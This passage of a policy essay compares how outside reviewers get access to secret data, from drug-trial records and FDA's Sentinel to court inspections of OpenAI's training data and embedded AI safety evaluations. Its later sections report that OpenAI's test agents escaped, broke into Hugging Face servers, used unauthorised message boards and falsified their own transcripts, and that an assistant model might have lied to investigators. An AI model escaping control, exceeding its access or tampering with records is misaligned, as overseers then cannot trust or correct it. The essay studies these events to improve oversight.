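Le Noury and colleagues checked only 93 of the 275 case report forms, although GSK had supplied all of them. The remote system, which they called "the periscope", showed one page of a form at a time, and they could not print, annotate or sort the pages. Only one person could realistically do the main reading, with a second for unclear cases. Checking the 93 forms took about a thousand hours. At that rate the full set would have taken nearly 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The forms they checked were also missing at least a thousand pages, with no apparent pattern.

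While the work was still under way, two members complained in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* (Jureidini and Nardo, 2014) that the system worked only with the software inside its single window and repeatedly required several passwords.

It is hard to say how much this limited the team's findings. Most of the evidence that changed the conclusion about paroxetine, including the count of 11 suicidal patients, came from the report on GSK's website. The forms for 31 paroxetine patients contained 159 side effects, 23 of which were missing from the company's lists. Twelve of those 23 were psychiatric. But the team had deliberately chosen patients who dropped out or became suicidal, so nobody can assume the same rate for the 182 forms the team didn't read.

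Policy 0070 would not have been a full substitute, because the EMA publishes only a few of the appendices to a trial report. The patient-by-patient lists of side effects that the team relied on were in an appendix it does not publish.

GSK could truthfully say that it had given its critics every form, and the British competition authority could say that it had let the hospital groups' advisers see the data. An AI developer could likewise say that it had shared its training data, even if the evaluator could view only one document at a time. A contract should therefore guarantee the working conditions that the hospital ruling called for and let two people classify the same documents independently. The evaluator should try a small task on the system before the agreed period begins.

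Today's platforms are considerably better than the periscope, but they were built for spreadsheets. The largest graphics machine that Vivli lists costs $280 a day and has 64 gigabytes of graphics memory, too little to hold the 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.3.

### Sentinel and the question that travels

Uploading data to a platform also creates another copy that someone could steal. The FDA avoids this with Sentinel, a system for monitoring drugs after approval that it launched in 2008, a year after Congress told it to build one. Sentinel uses insurance claims and medical records instead of trial data, and the FDA asks most of the questions. Its method could nevertheless work for any large collection of secret records:

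1. Each insurer or hospital network copies its records into a common format, with the same tables, column names and codes.
2. A coordinating centre checks the copies for gaps and impossible values.
3. When the FDA has a question, the centre sends every holder the same program.
4. Each holder runs it on its own computers, looks over the results and returns them, usually as totals.
5. The centre combines the results.

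Comparing totals can mislead when the groups of patients differ. In 2012, after doctors had reported many serious bleeds in patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner, the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare it with the older drug warfarin. Gut and brain bleeds appeared to be less common with dabigatran, but the comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups. In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare records, which did adjust for them, found more major gut bleeds with dabigatran but fewer strokes and deaths.

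For example, suppose several insurers report to the centre how many patients bled while taking each of two drugs, and the centre adds up the figures.

| | New drug | Old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 48 of 24,000 (2 per 1,000) | 8 of 8,000 (1 per 1,000) |
| 75 and over | 60 of 6,000 (10 per 1,000) | 176 of 22,000 (8 per 1,000) |
| Everyone | 108 of 30,000 (3.6 per 1,000) | 184 of 30,000 (6.1 per 1,000) |

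The new drug caused more bleeding in both age groups. It looks much safer in the bottom row only because doctors gave it mostly to younger people, who bleed less on either drug. The insurers could have returned results for each age group as easily as the totals, but only if whoever wrote the program had thought of age. Someone who can browse the records is more likely to notice a factor they forgot to ask about.

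### Sending a program to the training data

Sentinel is well suited to many questions about training data. An evaluator could send five developers the same program to search for the 500 virology papers from the data room example, and get back five numbers. The developers would first have to agree on a common format for recording where each document came from, when they collected it, which filters they applied and whether they used it in the final training run. The evaluator could then compare the developers without copying anyone's dataset or learning the rest of its contents.

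A program searching for exact titles would miss a paper the developer had translated or split into pieces. The evaluator would need to read some documents to discover such changes, so a distributed search would work best alongside a platform holding a random sample of the data.

Holders of health data often refuse to release very small counts, because a table showing one patient with a rare disease in a small town may identify that person. AI evaluators shouldn't copy this practice when they search for dangerous papers, because a small count may be the result that matters. If a developer says it removed all 500 papers and the program finds three, a rule that hid every number below ten would conceal the failure.

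The larger difficulty is that Sentinel relies on data holders with little reason to cheat. An insurer doesn't usually make the drug being studied, and the coordinating centre could compare any odd figures with those from other insurers. An AI developer would be answering questions about its own conduct, and nobody else would hold the same dataset.

The evaluator could include test documents in the search, such as obscure web pages that the model can reproduce and must therefore have been trained on. If the program didn't find them, the developer probably ran it on the wrong dataset. But this would not catch a developer that removed only the virology papers before running the program. Detecting that would require evidence of which data the developer used for training, which some evaluators hope to get from secure hardware.

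### Patients' privacy and trade secrets

Drug companies can share so much trial data partly because the records are sensitive mainly for what they reveal about patients' identities. Once the records are anonymized, a competitor can learn from them how well the drug worked, but not how to make it. Policy 0070 excludes the manufacturing process, so its success isn't evidence that companies would share their production methods on the same terms.

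A developer can remove users' names from a training dataset too, but the dataset would still reveal its mix of sources. A platform for training data would therefore need to impose a cooling-off period, as clean teams do, as well as check researchers' qualifications and plans.

The EMA's rules, like the FDA's practice with rejection letters, would suit safety test results better, because a developer would struggle to show the specific harm that the Court of Justice required. Results that show how to get around a safeguard would again be the exception.

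### Getting access before release

Outside researchers usually get trial data after the most important decision has been made. The EMA publishes its reports after its committee has given an opinion, and the re-analysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the article it corrected. AI evaluators, however, want to examine a model before its release, when the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back.

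Much of the delay comes from steps that a developer and an evaluator could complete in advance. Vivli already lets universities sign a master agreement that covers later requests. An AI platform could also approve people and contracts before a model was ready, and the developer could put its training data into the common format while assembling it. Only the evaluator's questions would then have to wait until the model was ready. Sentinel's partners similarly prepare their records before the FDA knows what it will ask.

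Access to training data would still be useful after a model's release, because developers are likely to reuse much of the data in their next model. If an evaluator found that a filter had missed 40 virology papers, the finding would come too late for the released model, but the developer could repair the filter before training the next one.

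## Court-ordered inspection of source code and AI training data

GSK chose to let its critics examine the records of Study 329, but a company sued in an American court has less choice. During discovery, which takes place before trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, including trade secrets, and a judge can punish a side that refuses. Newspapers and authors who accuse OpenAI of copying their work have used discovery to search the data used to train ChatGPT.

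### Who may read a competitor's secrets

Judges protect secret evidence with a protective order, which specifies who may see it and how they may use it. Federal rules let a judge require that a trade secret "be revealed only in a designated way". The judge must weigh the harm from disclosure against the other side's need for the material. The US Department of Justice explained this requirement in a brief that sought to keep sensitive competitive information from the defendants' business staff and in-house lawyers.

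Many orders have two tiers of confidentiality. A sample order from the US District Court for the District of Arizona, for example, uses the labels "Confidential" and "Confidential – For Counsel Only". The strictest tier is usually called "outside counsel only" or "attorneys' eyes only". It is open to a company's outside law firm and approved experts, but not to the company's managers and often not to its in-house lawyers.

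The best-known test for whether in-house lawyers may see confidential information comes from a 1984 trade dispute. U.S. Steel wanted its own lawyers to read confidential information from foreign steel exporters. The Court of International Trade gave access to other companies' outside lawyers but refused it to U.S. Steel's employees. The court accepted that these employees played no part in competitive decisions, but expected them to move into other roles at the company. It also thought nobody could keep several volumes of secrets separate from everything else they knew.

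The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this reasoning. In *US Steel Corporation v. United States*, Chief Judge Markey (1984) pointed out that some outside lawyers sit on their clients' boards, so whether a lawyer is an employee is a poor guide to the risk. Judges must look at what each lawyer does, and may deny access to any who take part in "competitive decisionmaking". This means advising on or sharing in a client's decisions about prices, product design and the like, made in light of similar information about a competitor. The GAO, a government watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts, applies the same test to support staff who handle protected documents.

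An evaluator from METR would pass this test as easily as they would meet a clean team's entry rules. But the appeals court refused to exclude people merely because they might change jobs, so the test would not keep out an evaluator who might later join a developer.

In the FTC's own hearings, nobody has to negotiate the protective order. The agency's rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require its judge to issue a standard text. That text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (16 CFR 3.31, Appendix A), has these main terms:

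- Outside lawyers may see confidential material if they are not employees of the accused company. Consultants may see it if they have no affiliation with the company and sign an agreement to obey the order.
- They may use it only for the case.
- Anyone who includes it in a court paper must also file a public version without it.
- Anyone who plans to use it at the hearing must warn its owner, who then has five days to ask for secrecy.
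- Consultants must return their documents and notes when they finish, and the duty of secrecy continues after the case ends.

### From source code to training data

In patent disputes over software, experts often need to read the other side's source code. The owner typically keeps it on an offline computer in a locked room. Visitors sign a log and may print only limited excerpts. A company must usually name its experts to the other side before they see anything, and the other side can object, for instance because an expert also works for a competitor. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides.

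OpenAI's opponents have examined its training data in much the same way. In 2024 the writers Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay agreed with OpenAI that their representatives could inspect the data in a secure room in San Francisco. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see it. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In October 2024 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York set separate inspection rules for the Times, the Daily News and the Daily News's sister papers in its *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). One clause calls the inspection computers "Source Code Computers", probably because the wording came from an earlier order about code.

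The two sides agreed on the rules and a judge approved them:

- The room was at OpenAI's offices or another place of its choice, and was open from 8:30am to 5pm on business days. OpenAI would try to keep the data available around the clock for long-running searches.
- OpenAI had to receive each visitor's name five business days before their first visit. Visitors signed a non-disclosure agreement, showed photo identification and logged their arrival and departure.
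- They worked on a secured laptop connected to a computer holding the data. Phones, cameras and drives stayed outside.
- They could ask for extra search software seven days ahead. OpenAI had to approve it, but could not withhold approval unreasonably.
- They typed notes on a separate computer and could take them away each day. The notes could include file names, match scores and the number of hits, but not the training data itself.
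- For court papers, they could request copies of limited excerpts. OpenAI had seven business days to supply them or object.

OpenAI could watch the visitors from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. It also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access. These rules avoid several faults that the British tribunal found in the hospital data room, where advisers could not take proper notes or talk freely. Microsoft accepted a similar arrangement the following March, the *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025).

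### Twenty-seven days in the room

OpenAI provided several hundred terabytes of text, more than a thousand times the size of Llama 3.3's weights. In a joint letter with OpenAI on 1 November 2024, the newspapers reported that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days inspecting the data, or about 230 hours if everyone stayed for the full opening hours. They had found millions of their articles but did not know how many more the data contained.

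Two weeks later they lost many of their results. The two sides give very different accounts of the inspection.

| | The newspapers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | OpenAI took months to agree to a protocol | The data were ready in June, and the final protocol was much the same as its first offer |
| Interruptions | Nearly a dozen in the first week | The newspapers' consultants overloaded the system with badly formed searches |
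| Software | OpenAI refused some tools and installed others late or wrongly | It installed hundreds of tools, but some requests were irrelevant or named software that doesn't exist |
| Loss of 14 November | OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results from one of two machines | A change that the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the newspapers were wrongly using for storage |

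The newspapers had "no reason to believe" that OpenAI erased the results on purpose, according to the letter that MediaPost quotes. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that "no actual data was lost" and that the newspapers only had to run their searches again.

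Although their accounts of the loss differ, both sides agree that a change to a machine under OpenAI's control destroyed the organisation of the newspapers' results. A file of matches isn't much use if nobody can tell which search produced it. The newspapers could take their notes with them, but not results that contained training data. An evaluator in the same position should insist on a nightly backup that the developer can't alter and a rule that nobody changes the machine without written notice.

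The dispute over software was also predictable. A developer can't install every program a visitor asks for, since one of them might copy data out, and a visitor doesn't know which tools will work until they have seen the data. Developers and evaluators could follow the FTC's approach and agree on a standard protocol and a list of approved tools before any particular evaluation. That could help them avoid a summer of arguing like the one OpenAI and the newspapers had.

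### The searches OpenAI may already have run

The newspapers had wanted OpenAI itself to search the training data. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyer replied that the company did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". The judge therefore had the parties set up the inspection room.

In July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that this statement was false. According to their motion, OpenAI's internal Project Giraffe had tools that could find the newspapers' articles in its training data, and OpenAI had run such searches before the inspection began. The newspapers say they learned the details only in April 2026, when an OpenAI employee testified under oath for the second time. The judge had ordered him to testify again after finding him badly prepared the first time.

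OpenAI responded in August that the newspapers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Most of what the employee said is redacted in the public copy of the newspapers' motion, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

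If the newspapers are right, they learned more from a day of questions than from many weeks in the inspection room. An AI evaluator should therefore begin by asking which searches the developer has already run, who ran them and what they found. Lying under oath is a crime, but a developer has little to lose by giving a vague answer in a voluntary evaluation, so the contract could at least require a named executive to sign the answer.

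### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users, which they could learn only from users' conversations. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other personal details removed, and the newspapers accepted this as a start.

OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI objected that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through millions of strangers' Gmail messages. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext. Wang refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein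 considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions in it, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The newspapers say that even this version hid some of their names and web domains, which made their articles harder to find. A developer that removes users' details from its logs should have to leave visible whatever the evaluator is looking for, just as drug companies must with side effects in the reports that the European Medicines Agency publishes.

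In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The newspapers say OpenAI later told them that 78 million of these had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the newspapers had access to the files for a year without knowing what they contained. The inspection protocol required a directory with brief descriptions, but evaluators need one they can use to identify which datasets matter.

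OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. That is about one in 830,000. The newspapers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, because OpenAI had deleted more than a million of the conversations chosen for it before producing them, and had replaced them with others.

A 5% gap would barely affect an estimate of something common, but reproductions were rare. If the missing million records had contained 24 of them, the total would roughly have doubled, and nobody knows whether they contained any. AI evaluators often look for rare behaviour too, such as a model sabotaging one task in a hundred thousand, so they should have the developer set the chosen records aside on the day they draw the sample.

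### Where the cases stand

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, five news organisations, and the Authors Guild with its fellow plaintiffs asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The main dispute is whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which needs no permission. The newspapers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the case.

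Almost three years have passed since the Times sued. The newest model that the newspapers asked about in their 2024 letter was GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced long ago. Legal compulsion gave the newspapers access, but a safety evaluation this slow would finish long after anyone could act on its results.

### Findings that can't leave the lawsuit

An expert in a lawsuit works for one side and looks only for what that side needs. If an expert searching training data for newspaper articles came across 40 of the dangerous virology papers that a developer claimed to have removed, a protective order like the FTC's would let the expert use the finding only for the case, not to warn the public or another developer. The FTC's order does, though, let the agency itself use confidential material for certain other legal duties. An order for AI inspections could similarly let experts report serious dangers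 to a named public authority.

The public may not learn much from the court papers, either. According to an order by Wang (2025) in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*, visitors' notes on OpenAI's training data count as "attorneys' eyes only", and the two sides argued over OpenAI's use of that label until the judge had to step in. PPC Land found that the September filings redacted much of what each side considered its strongest material.

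Judge Philip Nichols, dissenting in the U.S. Steel case, suggested another way to handle secret evidence. The court could appoint an expert trusted by both sides, who would read the documents and explain "in sanitized terms" what they revealed. This might work well for short secrets, such as a training method. The expert would learn the secret, and the evaluator would learn only whether the developer's description was true. But the parties would have to trust the expert's judgment, and an evaluator who couldn't see the evidence might not know what to ask.

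Courts can also penalise obstruction. If a company disobeys an order to produce evidence, federal rules allow the judge to treat the disputed facts as proved or to stop the company from contesting them. If it destroyed electronic records to deprive its opponent of them, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable to the company. An evaluation contract could include a milder penalty, with the published report listing any test the developer prevented or record it lost as a failure to support its claim. This would sometimes count honest accidents against a developer, but it could avoid most of them by keeping backups.

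### Would a court order access to weights?

No American court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to let an opponent inspect its weights. The OpenAI protocol covers only training data. Copyright plaintiffs usually don't need the weights, because they can look for their articles in the training data and in users' conversations. A judge weighing harm against need would probably make them try those sources first, since leaked weights would harm the developer far more than a leaked list of articles.

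Someone trying to show that a developer had faked a model's answers would have a better argument, because Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries barely help to show this. The judge would not have to order the developer to hand over a copy of the model. In the OpenAI inspection, the visitors used a laptop connected to a larger machine that held the data. Experts could use a similar laptop connected to a machine running the model, record activations, and take away only their notes and scores.

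Testing a model this way would require expensive chips, and the experts would need permission to run their own programs on them. It would also expose their test questions to the developer. OpenAI promised to monitor its visitors only to prevent copying, but it ran the computers, and the newspapers complained that it had shut down searches before they finished. An evaluator that wanted to reuse its questions on the next model would need more than the developer's promise not to read them.

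## Evaluators on OpenAI's premises in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI invited three researchers onto its premises, without the lawsuit that the newspapers had needed to get into its inspection room. The invitation followed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In November OpenAI agreed to host staff from four organisations for longer visits. These arrangements resembled a competition authority's data room, except that OpenAI owned the secrets, ran the computers and had developed the models being examined.

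### Three visits and 1,300 transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and took part under contract to METR. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening.

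The evaluators planned to stay two days. The British tribunal had found that too short for the hospital groups' advisers. Unlike those advisers, the evaluators could not complain to a tribunal, but OpenAI invited them back twice after their draft reports led to questions about the data.

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
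| Purpose | The original investigation | Find out how OpenAI had assembled the data; run more experiments | Work with a fuller set of data |
| Transcripts available | About 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Limit on AI analysis, in tokens (word fragments) per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |

Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI also supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

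OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method likely to miss anything OpenAI didn't already know to look for. For the third visit it used a simpler search that should have caught every agent that used the main message board. The investigators tested this by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. The newspapers had no such check on their searches, but evaluators could use it whenever a developer supplies two sets of records that refer to each other.

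The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could study the model's past actions without being able to test how it might act in other circumstances.

The investigators also had far too much to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person would need about 100 hours to read a single transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, and 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65 years of full-time work. So the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR accepted no payment but did accept free use of the model, and the team used about $400,000 worth in six days. That is within the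 range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire level 1 audit.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because copies of it made up the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. An evaluator could reduce this risk by also running another company's open-weight model on the developer's machines and comparing the two models' conclusions. Sending the transcripts to a rival developer's model over the internet would defeat the purpose of the data room.

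The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, another weakness in the evidence and one that economists in a competition case don't face. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. A data room for AI agents' records therefore has to guard against alterations by the agents as well as omissions by the developer.

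### The questions OpenAI agreed to

The investigation covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations.

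OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' own analysis supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

OpenAI had disclosed in a conference talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they had continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, or ask how training had produced the behaviour. They could therefore describe one week very thoroughly but not establish whether it was part of a pattern.

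In a competition case, the European Commission defines the questions, and the accused company can't choose which weeks of its conduct the Commission examines.

### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. Drug companies have a much narrower right under the EMA's Policy 0070, where the agency makes the final decision on commercial redactions.

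One of OpenAI's limits was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Readers can see which passages are paraphrased, but they can't check the original wording when the argument depends on it.

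Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on a description of what was missing. For example, a note in the report says that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. But a developer might object even to a description, and then readers wouldn't know that anything was missing. The report therefore opens with a redaction summary statement that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

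The statement lets readers distinguish a report with harmless deletions from one with a serious hidden gap. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe it, they could not have signed the statement, and its absence or changed wording would have warned readers. But the investigators decide what counts as important, and they can vouch only for information OpenAI showed them.

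OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that they worried that too uncomfortable a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

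Few evaluators are so candid about this problem, which will affect any evaluator who depends on invitations. Readers can allow for marked redactions, but not for sentences that investigators softened before anyone asked them to. FDA inspectors have less reason to soften their reports, because they can still return to a factory the year after writing a harsh one.

### Was it an independent investigation?

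Wijk and colleagues think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They were grateful that OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, answered their questions and gave them more data than it first offered.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators, reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions offered unacceptable. The objection applies at least as strongly to the August terms, because evaluators can't be sure of finding what a company wants to hide if that company sets the dates, supplies the evidence and edits the report.

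OpenAI's right to redact the August report did not keep out findings that the company would presumably have preferred not to publish, including that about 700 of its agents joined an attack on another company. But Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents, and the terms excluded almost every question about the company's own decisions. The report can reasonably be called independent as a study of how AI agents behave. It does not claim that OpenAI handled the incident well, and it is not evidence that the company did.

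### From "employee-like access" to four pilots

On 12 September, as details of the attack caused alarm, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before the assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

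OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal computations; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In a passage of the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

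| | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix faults | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; later, probably, OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
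| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

This is more than METR had in August. It can now query the relevant checkpoints and set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo planned to send six people for four months, which is long enough to follow up a surprising result.

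This access is also clearly less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. The team will have six weeks from early December. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

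Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different promise, made under an accord with the White House, and did not mention Altman's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the announcement, argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo nevertheless signed an agreement that gave it less access than that.

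Not every task needs that much access. Transluce can probably judge a set of tests without reading Slack, but an evaluator checking whether staff ignored a warning would have to read the messages they sent each other when it arrived.

Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An FDA adviser with a comparable tie to a drug company would have to disclose it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the protections that clean teams rely on most.

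### Findings about models the public can't use

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't demand a deletion merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the deletions affected its conclusions. These terms improve on August's because they at least rule out one bad reason for redaction.

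Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to requests to remove non-public information, and will list what access OpenAI granted and refused. But it agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that could matter more than any redaction. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these, so under Transluce's terms Wijk and colleagues could have published almost nothing about it.

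Like the limit on research data in FDA inspections, this restriction would let a developer hide a troublesome model by keeping it in-house. Yet an unreleased model can still attack another company's servers. To protect an unreleased product, a developer could ask evaluators to leave out the model's name and abilities but let them report how it misbehaved.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings. Transluce can also take a dispute to the committee if its contact at OpenAI and then the company's executives fail to resolve it. The committee's position is a little like that of the European Commission's Hearing Officers, except that a Hearing Officer can order disclosure. Transluce's published terms describe a right to raise concerns with the committee but set no deadline for an answer, which could be a problem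 in a six-week pilot.

### Talking to employees

Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four organisations could talk to employees.

Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, which helps when they know whom they want. But an engineer who thinks managers have ignored a warning would still have to let OpenAI know before talking to Apollo.

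Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken and a formal confirmation, unlike a casual conversation, commits the company to an answer. The rule works badly only if OpenAI refuses often, and Apollo's report would at least show those refusals.

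OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful. At the start of October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

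ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the three researchers' reply, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns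 or speaking out.

OpenAI did not disclose what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether they gave away a valuable secret or broke a rule while doing what the company had asked of them. OpenAI dismissed its own employees, the only people involved whom it had the power to dismiss. It signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks after the dismissals became public.

Members of a confidentiality ring know which documents are secret and who else belongs to the ring, because their undertakings specify both. An employee whose job includes answering an evaluator's questions needs the same certainty. OpenAI's list of approved staff could provide some of that certainty if everyone on it had written permission to discuss particular subjects and protection from dismissal for doing so in good faith. Without such permission and protection, an approved employee would be sensible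 to say as little as possible.

### "One part of one model's training"

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Apollo was supposed to test four claims: that training had not rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, that demanding tests did not provoke such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI now interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Under that interpretation, Apollo could test part of the first claim and very little of the other three.

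Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said the two sides were still in discussions and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence them. Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

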